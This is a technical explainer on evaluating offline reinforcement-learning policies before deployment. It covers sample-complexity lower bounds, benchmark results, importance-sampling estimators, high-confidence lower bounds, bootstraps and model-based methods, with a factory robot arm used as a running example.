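Past data can mislead when the environment has changed since the data was recorded. Suppose the baseline succeeded in 92.5% of its first 80,000 episodes, then the factory changed its parts supplier and the rate fell to 80% for the last 20,000. The average over the whole log is 90%, with a sampling error below half a percentage point, but the current rate is 80%. Using only the last 20,000 episodes gives the right answer, with an error of up to about one point. An engineer who knew when the supplier changed would accept the larger error, but without that date it is hard to tell how much of the log to discard.

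Past data can mislead when a robot will start its episodes from new positions, even if the robot itself hasn't changed. RoboFQE averages its estimate over the starting positions in its dataset, and Deng and colleagues warn that starting from different ones introduces additional error.

### Limits that no algorithm can avoid

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that in some environments no algorithm, however clever, can get reliable estimates from a reasonable amount of data, even under assumptions that make ordinary prediction easy.

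They describe each state and action by a *feature vector* $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers, with length at most 1. Their assumption of *realizability* is that, for every policy, the true Q-function at each step $h$ is a weighted sum of these features:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \theta_h^\pi \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

The engineer has therefore chosen the right kind of model and only has to find the weights $\theta$. Wang and colleagues also assume that the data vary as evenly as possible in all $d$ directions, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data is $1/d$, its largest possible value. For one-step episodes, ordinary linear regression would need a number of records roughly proportional to $d$. For episodes of $H$ steps, they constructed an environment in which any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error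 with 90% probability. The factory has two million records, but with $d = 20$ and the arm's 20 steps, this formula gives $10^{20}$.

The construction works as follows, with $m = d/2$:

1. Each step has $m$ ordinary states and one special state. In an ordinary state, one action leads to the special state of the next step, and the other leads to an ordinary state. Nothing leads out of the special states.
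2. The data contain every ordinary state and both actions in equal numbers, but never a special state. The ordinary states' features already point in all $d$ directions, so the data satisfy the coverage assumption perfectly.
3. The special state's feature vector is the sum of $m$ of the ordinary ones, divided by $\sqrt{m}$. Because values are linear in the features, its value is $\sqrt{m}$ times that of the action leading from an ordinary state to the next special state.
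4. That action is worth exactly as much as the special state it leads to. Each step back from the end of the episode therefore multiplies the value by $\sqrt{m}$.
5. In the data, the only rewards other than zero come at the last step. They are $+1$ or $-1$, like a coin toss, with an average of $r_0$.

The episode starts in a special state. If the coin is fair, so that $r_0 = 0$, every policy is worth 0. If $r_0 = m^{-H/2}$, the $H$ multiplications raise the value to 1. Distinguishing the two cases requires detecting whether the coin has this tiny bias, which takes about $1/r_0^2 = m^H$ tosses. Regression would give an estimate that is correct on average but varies too much between datasets to be useful.

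Wang and colleagues add a version that closely resembles the owner's decision. At the start, the agent chooses between two actions. One is like keeping the old controller: it earns a guaranteed 0.5 and ends the episode. The other leads into the environment just described, which is worth either 0 or 1. Choosing reliably between them takes the same enormous amount of data.

Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021) proved in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that similar limits apply to tasks without a fixed end. When $d\gamma^2 > 1$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with $d$, even if the data cover the features as evenly as possible. If coverage is slightly less even, so that the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is $\gamma^2/d$, even infinite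 data are not enough in some cases.

One can object that these datasets leave out the very states that matter, so the fault lies in measuring coverage by features. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) answered this objection in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. They required *concentrability*, a much stricter kind of coverage. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the data and $\nu$ is any distribution of states and actions that some policy could produce at some step, then

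$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

The data must cover every reachable state. Realizability also holds, and the problem is made easier still by giving the algorithm only two possible Q-functions to choose from. Even with $C \le 16$, there are environments with $S$ states in which any algorithm needs on the order of $S^{1/3}$ records to find a good policy. For a robot that works from camera images, $S$ is enormous.

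The difficulty in this case is superfluous data, which Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. The dataset includes states no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. A log from real operation can't contain unreachable states, so they proved a second theorem for data that actual policies produced. The minimum number of samples is then roughly the smallest of $S^{1/3}/(\log S)^2$, $2^{C/32}$ and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. This bound is large only when coverage is fairly poor, because the middle term is only 4 at $C = 64$ and doesn't reach a billion until $C$ is about 960.

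All three papers prove worst-case results, which show that bad environments exist but not that an assembly line is one of them. To get a guarantee, an engineer still has to rule those environments out, and that takes further assumptions.

One is that the candidate stays close to the data. Wang and colleagues use a factor $C_h \ge 1$ for how far the candidate's features at step $h$ can go beyond those in the data. With $N$ records per step, the squared error of a regression estimate is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

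$$\Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H} C_h\Big)\, d\,H^5 \sqrt{\frac{d\log(dH/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Whether the bound is useful depends on the product of the $C_h$. If every $C_h$ is 1.1, the product over 20 steps is 6.7, and offsetting it takes 45 times as much data. If every $C_h$ is 2, the product is about a million, and offsetting it takes a trillion times as much data. A candidate that differs only slightly from the baseline is far easier to evaluate, but it has less room to improve on the baseline.

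The main alternative is *completeness*, which means that for any Q-function the model can represent, it can also represent the one-step target $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$, averaged over possible next states. Together with good feature coverage, completeness reduces the data requirement from exponential to polynomial in $H$ and $d$. But the condition is demanding. Foster and colleagues note that adding a single function to the model can violate it, so a more flexible network is not necessarily safer. Checking it also requires the transition rule, which is unknown.

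### How accurate estimates are in practice

Benchmarks can show how estimators perform on less contrived problems. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, which became a model for later benchmarks. For each simulated task, an estimator gets a fixed dataset and between 10 and 96 policies to evaluate. Fu and colleagues ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true performance. They scored the estimators on absolute error, correct ranking of the policies, and *regret*, which here means the difference in true performance between the best available policy and the one with the highest estimate.

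In one part of DOPE, the data come from varied online training runs and most of the policies were trained offline on those same data, so coverage is good. In the other part, the data come from sources such as human demonstrations and random exploration, and the policies often differ quite a lot from the behavior in the data. No method came close to perfect on any measure. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, was 0.69 with good coverage and 0.25 without it.

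Fitted Q-evaluation was among the best methods in both parts, but on some tasks it severely overestimated poor policies, which is the worst kind of mistake for an owner. A learned model of the environment gave nearly the same value to every policy on the tasks where it did badly.

More recent methods do better. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) trains a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into realistic data, to generate short stretches of behaviour. It steers the model towards the candidate's actions and away from the baseline's, then joins the stretches into whole episodes. If the candidate is never more than $\kappa$ times as likely as the baseline to take an action, the bias in the method's error bound grows with $\kappa^w$, where $w$ is the length of a stretch. For whole episodes of length $T$, the factor would be $\kappa^T$. With $\kappa = 2$, the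 factor is 256 for eight-step stretches, the length that worked best, but would have more than 200 digits for the 768-step episodes in the main experiments.

Across five simulated tasks and three measures, STITCH-OPE beat six other estimators in 11 of 15 comparisons. Its rank correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.96. But a good score on one measure didn't ensure a good score on the others. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it had the lowest error and the best ranking, yet the policy it ranked first fell short of the best policy by 11% of the range between the worst and best policies. The top choices of two less accurate methods fell short by only 4%. STITCH-OPE's error also grew steadily as episodes became longer, partly because longer episodes have larger returns.

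There is less evidence from physical robots. Deng and colleagues tested RoboFQE on a small arm that stacks blocks, using data from 150 human demonstrations and 100 attempts by another policy. The three policies they evaluated had true success rates of 33%, 58.5% and 81%, and RoboFQE's estimates were off by 7.5% on average. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, that would be an error of nearly seven percentage points, too much for the owner of the assembly line. RoboFQE was still more accurate than the world models, whose estimates were off by 10% to 25%, even though the automatic judge that labelled the recorded attempts as successes or failures was right only 83% of the time.

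*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports two further results from real robots. In one study, researchers scored six versions of a policy by how closely their actions matched recorded ones. The scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with real success, so agreement with past behaviour is a poor substitute for an estimate of return. In another study, a method based on Q-values ranked 15 grasping policies almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But those policies' success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, and policies that far apart are much easier to rank than two that succeed 89% and 91% of the time.

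NeoRL-2 tests whether offline training beats the controller that produced the data, which is closer to what the owner wants to know. Gao and colleagues built seven simulated tasks with the narrow data, delays and outside influences they had met in industry. Current methods often struggled to outperform the existing controller. In January 2026 Han and colleagues reported the best overall results on NeoRL-2 and an older benchmark, but a method can outperform other methods on average and still do worse than the existing controller on a particular task.

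### Trials that papers leave out

Published results for offline training can also look better than what an owner would get on the first run. As Fellows and colleagues complained, designers often choose hyperparameters by running policies in the real environment. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) distinguish "zero-shot" offline learning, in which one policy goes straight from training to use, from training several policies and trying them out before deployment. Many papers implicitly try out several policies and report the best one's score without saying how many trials it took. If the factory tried eight versions of the candidate for 100 episodes each, it would run unproven policies on the line 800 times before deployment.

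Jackson and colleagues designed a test that counts these trials:

1. For each algorithm and dataset, they trained 20 policies with hyperparameters drawn at random from a fixed range.
2. They ran each policy for many episodes and stored the returns.
3. They picked eight of the policies at random and simulated a tuning process that sees one stored return at a time. A *bandit* algorithm decided which policy to try next, favouring those with a high average so far or few trials.
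4. After each trial, they noted the true average return of the policy that looked best at that point, and they repeated the simulation 500 times.

The result is a curve of true performance against the number of trials. Papers have usually reported performance at the far right of this curve, where tuning is unlimited, but an owner who can't run any trials is at the far left.

No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. Of the ten tested, ReBRAC ranked first at some number of trials on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Both keep the new policy close to the recorded actions. Three algorithms that train inside a learned model of the environment did badly on everything except simulated walking and running, the kind of task on which their designers had originally tested them. On the other datasets, they never ranked above sixth or beat *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions,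 at any number of trials. They did badly even though their code had the advantage of containing the real environment's rule for when an episode ends. Jackson and colleagues kept that rule to make the comparison fair, but they call it unrealistic.

A few trials sometimes made the choice of policy worse. On one Hopper dataset, ReBRAC produced "distractor" policies, which had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum. Suppose a steady policy always earns 85, while three erratic ones each earn 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. After one episode of the steady policy alone, the choice is correct, but after one episode of each policy, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one erratic policy has scored 100 and looks best.

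## How is a lower bound computed from past data?

*Importance sampling* reweights the episodes in the factory's log to estimate the candidate policy's performance, because a simple average of the logged returns would measure only the baseline policy. A statistical inequality then converts the reweighted returns into a lower confidence bound. Neither step requires a model of the factory, but the method can require a huge amount of data.

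### Reweighting the log

Write $\pi_b$ for the baseline, $\pi$ for the candidate and $H$ for the number of decisions in an episode. The *importance weight* of a recorded trajectory $\tau$ is the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \frac{d_0(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{d_0(s_1)\prod_t \pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)} = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

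The distribution of starting states $d_0$ and the transition rule $T$ cancel, and these are the two factors that nobody knows. Only the action probabilities remain, and the engineer can get those from the two programs. Now multiply each return $R(\tau)$ by its weight and take the average over the episodes that the baseline produces:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\pi_b}}[\,w(\tau)R(\tau)\,] = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)R(\tau) = J(\pi).$$

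So the reweighted average is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that the argument still holds for a partially observed process if the policies choose actions from the current observation. The argument fails for the creaking parts because the true probability of a gentle push depended on something missing from the log.

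If the candidate sometimes takes actions the baseline never takes, the sum leaves out the episodes with those actions, in effect giving them a return of zero. Thomas and colleagues rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so leaving episodes out can only lower the estimate, and the lower bound remains valid. For example, if the candidate pushes with 8 newtons and the log has only 5-newton pushes, the method counts every 8-newton episode as a zero.

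### What a recorded episode is worth

Suppose each of the arm's 20 decisions is a choice between two movements, and the baseline picks either with probability 0.5. The candidate prefers one of them and picks it with probability 0.9. Every preferred movement in a recorded episode multiplies the weight by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and every other movement multiplies it by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. For a log of 100,000 episodes, this gives:

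| Preferred movements in the episode | Expected number in the log | Weight of each | Share of the candidate's own episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 127,000 | 12% |
| 19 | 1.9 | 14,200 | 27% |
| 18 | 18 | 1,570 | 29% |
| 17 | 109 | 175 | 19% |
| 16 or fewer | 99,871 | 19 or less | 13% |

About 129 recorded episodes have to represent 87% of the episodes the candidate would produce. The largest possible weight is $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000, and the log has a 9% chance of containing an episode with that weight. Without one, the estimate leaves out the 12% of the candidate's episodes that would have that weight. A single successful episode with that weight would add 1.27 to the average and put the estimated success rate above 100%.

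The *effective sample size* measures this loss. It is the number of episodes run with the candidate itself that would be as informative as the $n$ recorded ones, roughly $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. This rule of thumb ignores any link between an episode's weight and its return. For one decision, the mean squared ratio is $0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$. Over 20 decisions it is $1.64^{20}$, or about 19,800, so the factory's 100,000 episodes are about as informative as five run with the candidate.

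A candidate closer to the policy that collected the data is much easier to evaluate. If it picks the preferred movement with probability 0.6, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, the mean squared weight is $1.04^{20} \approx 2.2$, and the log's effective sample size is about 45,600 episodes.

Long episodes remove this advantage. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Even if the mean squared weight is only 1.04 per decision, it grows to about 80,000 over a one-day episode. The longer of the two logs that Zhan and colleagues used covers about 600 days, so it would be worth less than a hundredth of one episode.

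### Estimators that waste less data

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so there is no reason to multiply an early reward by the ratios of later decisions. *Per-decision importance sampling* weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point. With $\rho_t = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$, the estimate from one episode is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\,(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t)\,r_t.$$

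In the cooling plant, the day's first reward would be multiplied by one ratio instead of 288. This wouldn't help with the arm, because its only reward comes at the end.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest recorded returns, so an estimated success rate can't exceed 100%, but it also makes the estimate biased. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, explain that with a single episode the weight cancels out, leaving an estimate of the baseline's performance. As data accumulate, the estimate moves towards the candidate's performance. So if the candidate is worse than the baseline, the estimate is too high on average when data are scarce.

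The *doubly robust* estimator uses a learned Q-function, $\hat Q$, as a first guess and applies the weights only to its errors. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from single decisions to whole episodes. Starting from $\hat J_{H+1} = 0$ and working backwards, they compute

$$\hat J_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat J_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big), \qquad \hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a).$$

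The estimate is the average of $\hat J_1$ over the episodes. The average of $\rho_t\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ over the baseline's random choice of action equals $\hat V(s_t)$, so the two terms cancel on average and a bad $\hat Q$ doesn't bias the estimate. For this to hold, the engineer must fit $\hat Q$ and train the candidate on episodes that are left out of the average. If $\hat Q$ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

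Suppose the arm's choice of movements made no difference, and chance decided each episode at the last moment, with a 90% probability of success. A perfect $\hat Q$ would equal 0.9 everywhere, and the estimate from one episode would simplify to $0.9 + w(R - 0.9)$. For the candidate that picks the preferred movement with probability 0.9, the standard error over 100,000 episodes would fall from 42 percentage points to 13, which is still far too large for an owner who needs to tell 89% from 91%.

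Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased estimator can have lower variance in problems like this one unless it assumes more about the environment, for instance that the recorded state contains everything relevant. The remaining error comes from chance in the environment, which the weights magnify.

In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) accepted a small bias to reduce variance. They combined the doubly robust formula with weighted importance sampling, then blended the result with a learned model's prediction. Their estimates are good point estimates, often with a mean squared error orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods, but they are not lower bounds.

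### From an estimate to a bound

For independent values between 0 and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound by subtracting $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the sample average. Ordinary returns have $b = 1$, but the arm's reweighted returns have $b = 127{,}000$. With 100,000 episodes, the amount subtracted from the arm's estimated success rate is therefore nearly 500, although a success rate cannot exceed 1.

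Thomas and colleagues solved this problem by cutting off the large values. They replaced the weighted return $X_i$ of each episode $i$ with $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$, where $c$ is a chosen cutoff. Since $Y_i$ is never larger than $X_i$, the mean of $Y$ is at most the mean of $X$, which is at most $J(\pi)$. Any lower bound on the mean of $Y$ is therefore also a lower bound on the candidate's performance, and the values now lie between 0 and $c$. The cutoff biases the estimate downward, which is the safe direction for a lower bound.

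To the cut values they applied an *empirical Bernstein* inequality, due to Maurer and Pontil, which uses the variance observed in the sample. With a single cutoff, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2 s_Y^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s_Y^2$ are the sample mean and variance of the $Y_i$. A high cutoff makes the last two terms large, while a low one discards too much of $\bar Y$. The cutoff must not depend on the episodes in the formula, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using one twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest. The episodes may come from several different baseline policies, which is useful if the factory has updated its controller over the years.

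They tested the bound on *mountain car*, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They had 100,000 episodes of 20 steps from a mediocre policy and evaluated a somewhat better one. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest was about 316, although values over a billion were possible. These are the 95% lower bounds from four inequalities:

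| Inequality | Lower bound | What makes it loose |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 | The cutoff, which worked best at about 100 |
| Anderson | 0.055 | The largest value observed |
| Empirical Bernstein, no cutoff | −129,703 | The largest possible value, divided by $n$ |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | The largest possible value, divided by $\sqrt n$ |

The last two bounds are valid but useless, because a return scaled to lie between 0 and 1 is always above −129,703. Anderson's inequality gives a usable number, but it requires all the episodes to come from the same policy.

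A more realistic test used a simulator built from the records of a large company's website. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With data from two million visitors, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With five million, it was 0.0803. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect two million within weeks. A robot arm that takes 47 seconds per episode, like the one Fang and colleagues used, would need almost three years of nonstop running to collect as many episodes.

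Suppose the factory reserves 80,000 episodes from the assembly-line arm for computing the bound. A candidate that picks its preferred movement with probability 0.6 would get a bound about 1.5 points below its true success rate. If it succeeds 95% of the time, the bound is about 93.5%, which is above the owner's 90%. The candidate that uses 0.9 would get a bound under 30% even with the best cutoff and a nearly perfect success rate.

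The doubly robust estimator can't simply replace $X_i$ in the formula, because the cutoff only works for values that can't be negative. In the example above, a failed episode with a weight of 1,000 contributes $0.9 - 900$. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals for their estimator are usually too pessimistic in practice, and they use a normal approximation instead.

### Testing one candidate once

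The inequality holds for a policy chosen without using the data, but a training algorithm searches for the policy that does best on that data. If 20 unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues therefore use only one fifth of the log to search for a policy, test a single candidate once on the rest, and allow the method to return "no solution found".

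One alternative is to test all 20 candidates and divide $\delta$ equally among them, so each gets 0.25%. In the inequality above, this increases the variance term by 35% and the cutoff term by 81%. That may be acceptable for 20 candidates, but an optimiser can test thousands. In an approval experiment, Jiang and Li computed bounds for 40 combinations of data split and policy and kept the policy with the highest bound. That bound was therefore more likely to be too high than its nominal error rate suggests.

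During the search, the algorithm can also predict the lower bound that the test data would give for each policy it considers. Among the policies likely to pass the test, it chooses the one with the highest estimated performance. If none is likely to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound.

With little data the search tends to overfit, proposing a policy that looks excellent on its fifth of the log and then fails the test. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the form

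$$\mu_\alpha(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_b(a \mid s),$$

and choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation, meaning repeated training on part of the search data and checking on the rest. In the arm example, mixing a quarter of the bold candidate with three quarters of the baseline gives $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. That is exactly the modest candidate, and it raises the value of the log from five episodes to 45,600. The factory gives up much of the possible improvement in return for a policy it can evaluate. On mountain car, this restriction cut the data needed for a first guaranteed improvement from 900 episodes to 400.

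After a candidate is refused, its owner may be tempted to collect another month of data and test again. Even if each test has a 5% error rate, the risk of an error over several tests is higher. The inequality above holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, so an owner who wants to check the bound continually needs one that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

### Approximate bounds that need less data

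The exact inequality allows for the worst distribution that fits the assumptions, and real data are rarely that bad. Thomas and colleagues compared it with two approximations. *Student's t-test* assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed and subtracts a multiple of its standard error. The *bootstrap* draws $n$ values at random from the $n$ observed ones, with replacement, and computes their average. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the fifth percentile of the averages serves as a 95% lower bound. Thomas and colleagues used a version called BCa, which corrects for skewed data.

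They first tried all three methods on artificial data with a long upper tail like that of importance-weighted returns, using samples of 20 to 2,000 values. Each method's bound was allowed to exceed the true mean 5% of the time. Over 100,000 trials at each sample size, the exact bound never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as they grew, while BCa's stayed at around 5%.

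This caution requires a lot of data. The bootstrap, which is an approximation, could justify an improvement on mountain car with as few as 50 episodes. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximations "semi-safe", because their guarantee depends on an assumption that is reasonable but false. The repeated version of their algorithm, Daedalus, keeps collecting data with the policies it approves. With each of the three methods, fewer than 0.6% of its approvals on mountain car were wrong, and none were wrong on a small grid world or a marketing problem. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee a similarly low error rate in other settings, such as a factory.

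The bootstrap can only redraw episodes that are in the log. In the arm example, the log is probably missing the all-preferred episodes that make up 12% of the candidate's behaviour. With returns between 0 and 1, a missing heavy episode usually makes the estimate too low, which is safe. But if the factory scored a success as 0 and a failure as −1, a missing heavy failure would make the candidate look better than it is. Hanna and colleagues saw this kind of problem in preliminary experiments, where the bootstrap gave overconfident bounds until they rescaled the returns.

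They also proposed bootstrapping a learned model. Their algorithm resamples the episodes, fits a model of the environment to each resample, runs the candidate in every model and takes the fifth percentile of the results as the bound. This needed much less data than bootstrapping weighted returns. But resampling measures only the uncertainty due to limited data, not the error of a model with the wrong form. When they fitted an unsuitable type of model to a task with cliffs, the bound quickly settled on a value that was too low. An unsuitable model could also have made it too high. Their other method bootstraps Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimator, which converges to the right answer even if the model is wrong. They recommend this method when the quality of the model is unknown, and the exact inequality when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data.

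In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) tested these bootstraps on policies that were still being trained. In each of ten rounds on the mountain car task, they received 300 new episodes from a policy whose action probabilities they had to estimate. They used 20 episodes for training and the rest to compute the bound. Two of the three training algorithms produced policies better than the old one. Weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement, because the new policies differed too much from the old one. The model-based and doubly robust bootstraps detected it, in one case by the fourth round.

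Radi and colleagues used fresh data in each round to avoid the multiple-testing problem. Fresh data keep each test valid, but the chance that at least one unsafe policy passes still grows over repeated tests. If ten unsafe policies in a row each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%.

### Intervals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to get more out of small datasets by generating artificial episodes. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, present a method called DR-PPI that does so without trusting the generator. It trains a generative model on half of the real data, runs the candidate in it and averages the returns. It then corrects this average using the other half:

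$$\hat J = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tilde\tau_i)}_{\text{artificial episodes}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n/2}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2}\Big(w(\tau_j)R(\tau_j) - \tilde R_j\Big)}_{\text{correction from real episodes}}.$$

Here $\tilde R_j$ is the average return of artificial episodes that begin in the same state as real episode $j$. If the generator overestimates returns, both the first term and $\tilde R_j$ are too high, and the errors cancel on average. The two halves then swap roles, and the final estimate averages the two results.

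The table gives the widths of two-sided 95% intervals on four problems. "Naive mixing" means treating the artificial episodes as if they were real.

| Problem | True value | Importance sampling with bootstrap | Naive mixing with bootstrap | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −429 | 1,982 | 50, missed the true value | 1,918 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | −0.56 | 1.48 | 0.007, missed | 1.19 |
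| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 1,976 | 272 | 142, missed | 282 |
| Potassium treatment, hospital records | 0.746 | 1.09 | 0.007, missed | 1.19 |

Naive mixing produced very narrow intervals that missed the true value, which would badly mislead an owner who relied on them. DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repeated runs, but they were clearly narrower than those from plain importance sampling only on the sepsis problem. The artificial data remove the generator's share of the uncertainty but don't reduce the variation in the correction term's weights.

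Mandyam and colleagues suggest computing both intervals and using the narrower one. Each may miss the true value 5% of the time, so the chosen one could miss as much as 10% of the time. The guarantee for DR-PPI also holds only as the amount of data goes to infinity. They sometimes cut off the largest weights, and their theory doesn't account for the resulting bias. A cutoff leaves a lower bound valid, but it can push the upper end of a two-sided interval below the true value.

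*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers environments small enough to list every state in a table. The method counts how often each action led from one state to another, estimates probabilities from those counts, and uses them to generate new datasets under the old policy. It evaluates the candidate on each dataset, and the spread of the results gives the interval. The method needs only individual transitions, so it can use fragments of episodes. It can also estimate the old policy's action probabilities from the data if nobody recorded them.

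On a two-state problem with 100 episodes, the new method's 95% intervals had an average width of 1.36, compared with 1.53 for resampling whole episodes, and both kinds of interval contained the true value slightly more than 90% of the time. With 50 episodes from a grid world with a cliff, the new method's narrower intervals contained the true value in only 72% of runs, compared with 93% for resampling whole episodes. An owner with only those 50 episodes could not have detected the shortfall. With 1,000 episodes, the new method reached 94%.

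Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) use the 2015 bound as a training objective in *Hi-CoLA*. Their policy controls buses that can leave a fixed route to pick up passengers on request. They make many slightly altered copies of the existing policy, compute a 90% lower bound for each, and train a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters. They then adjust the policy to raise the predicted bound, stopping when the new policy differs too much from the existing one for the importance weights to be reliable.

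In simulation, the average ridership in the worst 5% of outcomes rose from 57.1 passengers an hour to 63.5. Daedalus reached 57.5, and the best of three ordinary offline algorithms reached 62.0. A second simulation used a real bus route in Chicago. Kang and colleagues describe the improvement as guaranteed, but training searches for the policy with the highest predicted bound, and they describe no final test on episodes that the search hadn't used. Without that test, the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the policy that training produces. Setting aside most of the log and using it to compute the bound once, after training, would fix this.

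### When the weights do not exist

All the exact bounds require the old controller to have chosen its actions with known, varied probabilities, so they can't be used with the deterministic controllers common in industry. If the candidate departs from such a controller in 5% of its decisions, 64% of its 20-step episodes contain at least one departure. The method counts all of those episodes as failures, so the bound can't exceed 36% however much data there is. Hanna and colleagues recommend the model-based bootstrap when the weights fail, but they warn that data from a deterministic controller are a problem for any method because they contain so little variety.

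Human operators vary their actions, but nobody logs the probabilities. An engineer can estimate them from the data, but errors in the estimates can multiply across steps. If every ratio is 10% too high, the weight for a 20-step run is too high by a factor of $1.1^{20}$, or 6.7. Mandyam and colleagues measured the effect of wrong probabilities on their inventory problem, where the old policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability, about 9% each. When they misstated most of these probabilities by one percentage point, DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% to 90%, and an error of two points lowered it to 82%.

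The inequalities also assume that episodes are independent. This is plausible for a robot arm that starts afresh with each part, but less so for a building's cooling plant, where heat carries over from one day to the next and hot days often follow one another. As a result, 600 days of the plant's records contain less information than 600 independent episodes would.

The factory can supply the missing probabilities by making the baseline slightly random and recording the probability of each choice. Suppose the arm pushes with 8 newtons instead of 5 in a random 10% of episodes, and the candidate differs from the baseline only in always using 8. The 8-newton episodes get a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 0. A log of 100,000 episodes then gives as much information as 10,000 episodes of the candidate, because the arm actually made the new push in 10,000 of them, with whatever damage that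 caused. If the arm used 8 newtons in only 1% of episodes, the factory would risk 1,000 episodes and learn correspondingly less.

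## Can a learned model predict the first run?

An engineer can also fit a model of the assembly line to the log and run the candidate policy inside it. This needs no importance weights, so it can be used even if the baseline always gives the same command in the same situation. But the model will also predict the result of an 8-newton push when the log contains only 5-newton pushes, and a single model's output doesn't show that this prediction is an extrapolation.

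Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *SOReL and TOReL*, get such a sign by fitting several models and comparing their predictions. SOReL (Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning) trains a policy inside the models and predicts how well the policy will perform on its first run. TOReL (Tuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning) uses similar predictions to choose the hyperparameters of other training algorithms. Fellows and colleagues published the final version in 2026 as *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

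### One policy for many possible factories

SOReL is a *Bayesian* method, which means that it represents uncertainty about the environment by a probability distribution over possible environments. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model that predicts the reward and next state. A *prior* distribution $p(\theta)$ expresses what the engineer thinks before seeing any data. The dataset $D_N$, with $N$ recorded decisions, turns it into the *posterior*

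$$p(\theta \mid D_N) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(r_i, s'_i \mid s_i, a_i, \theta).$$

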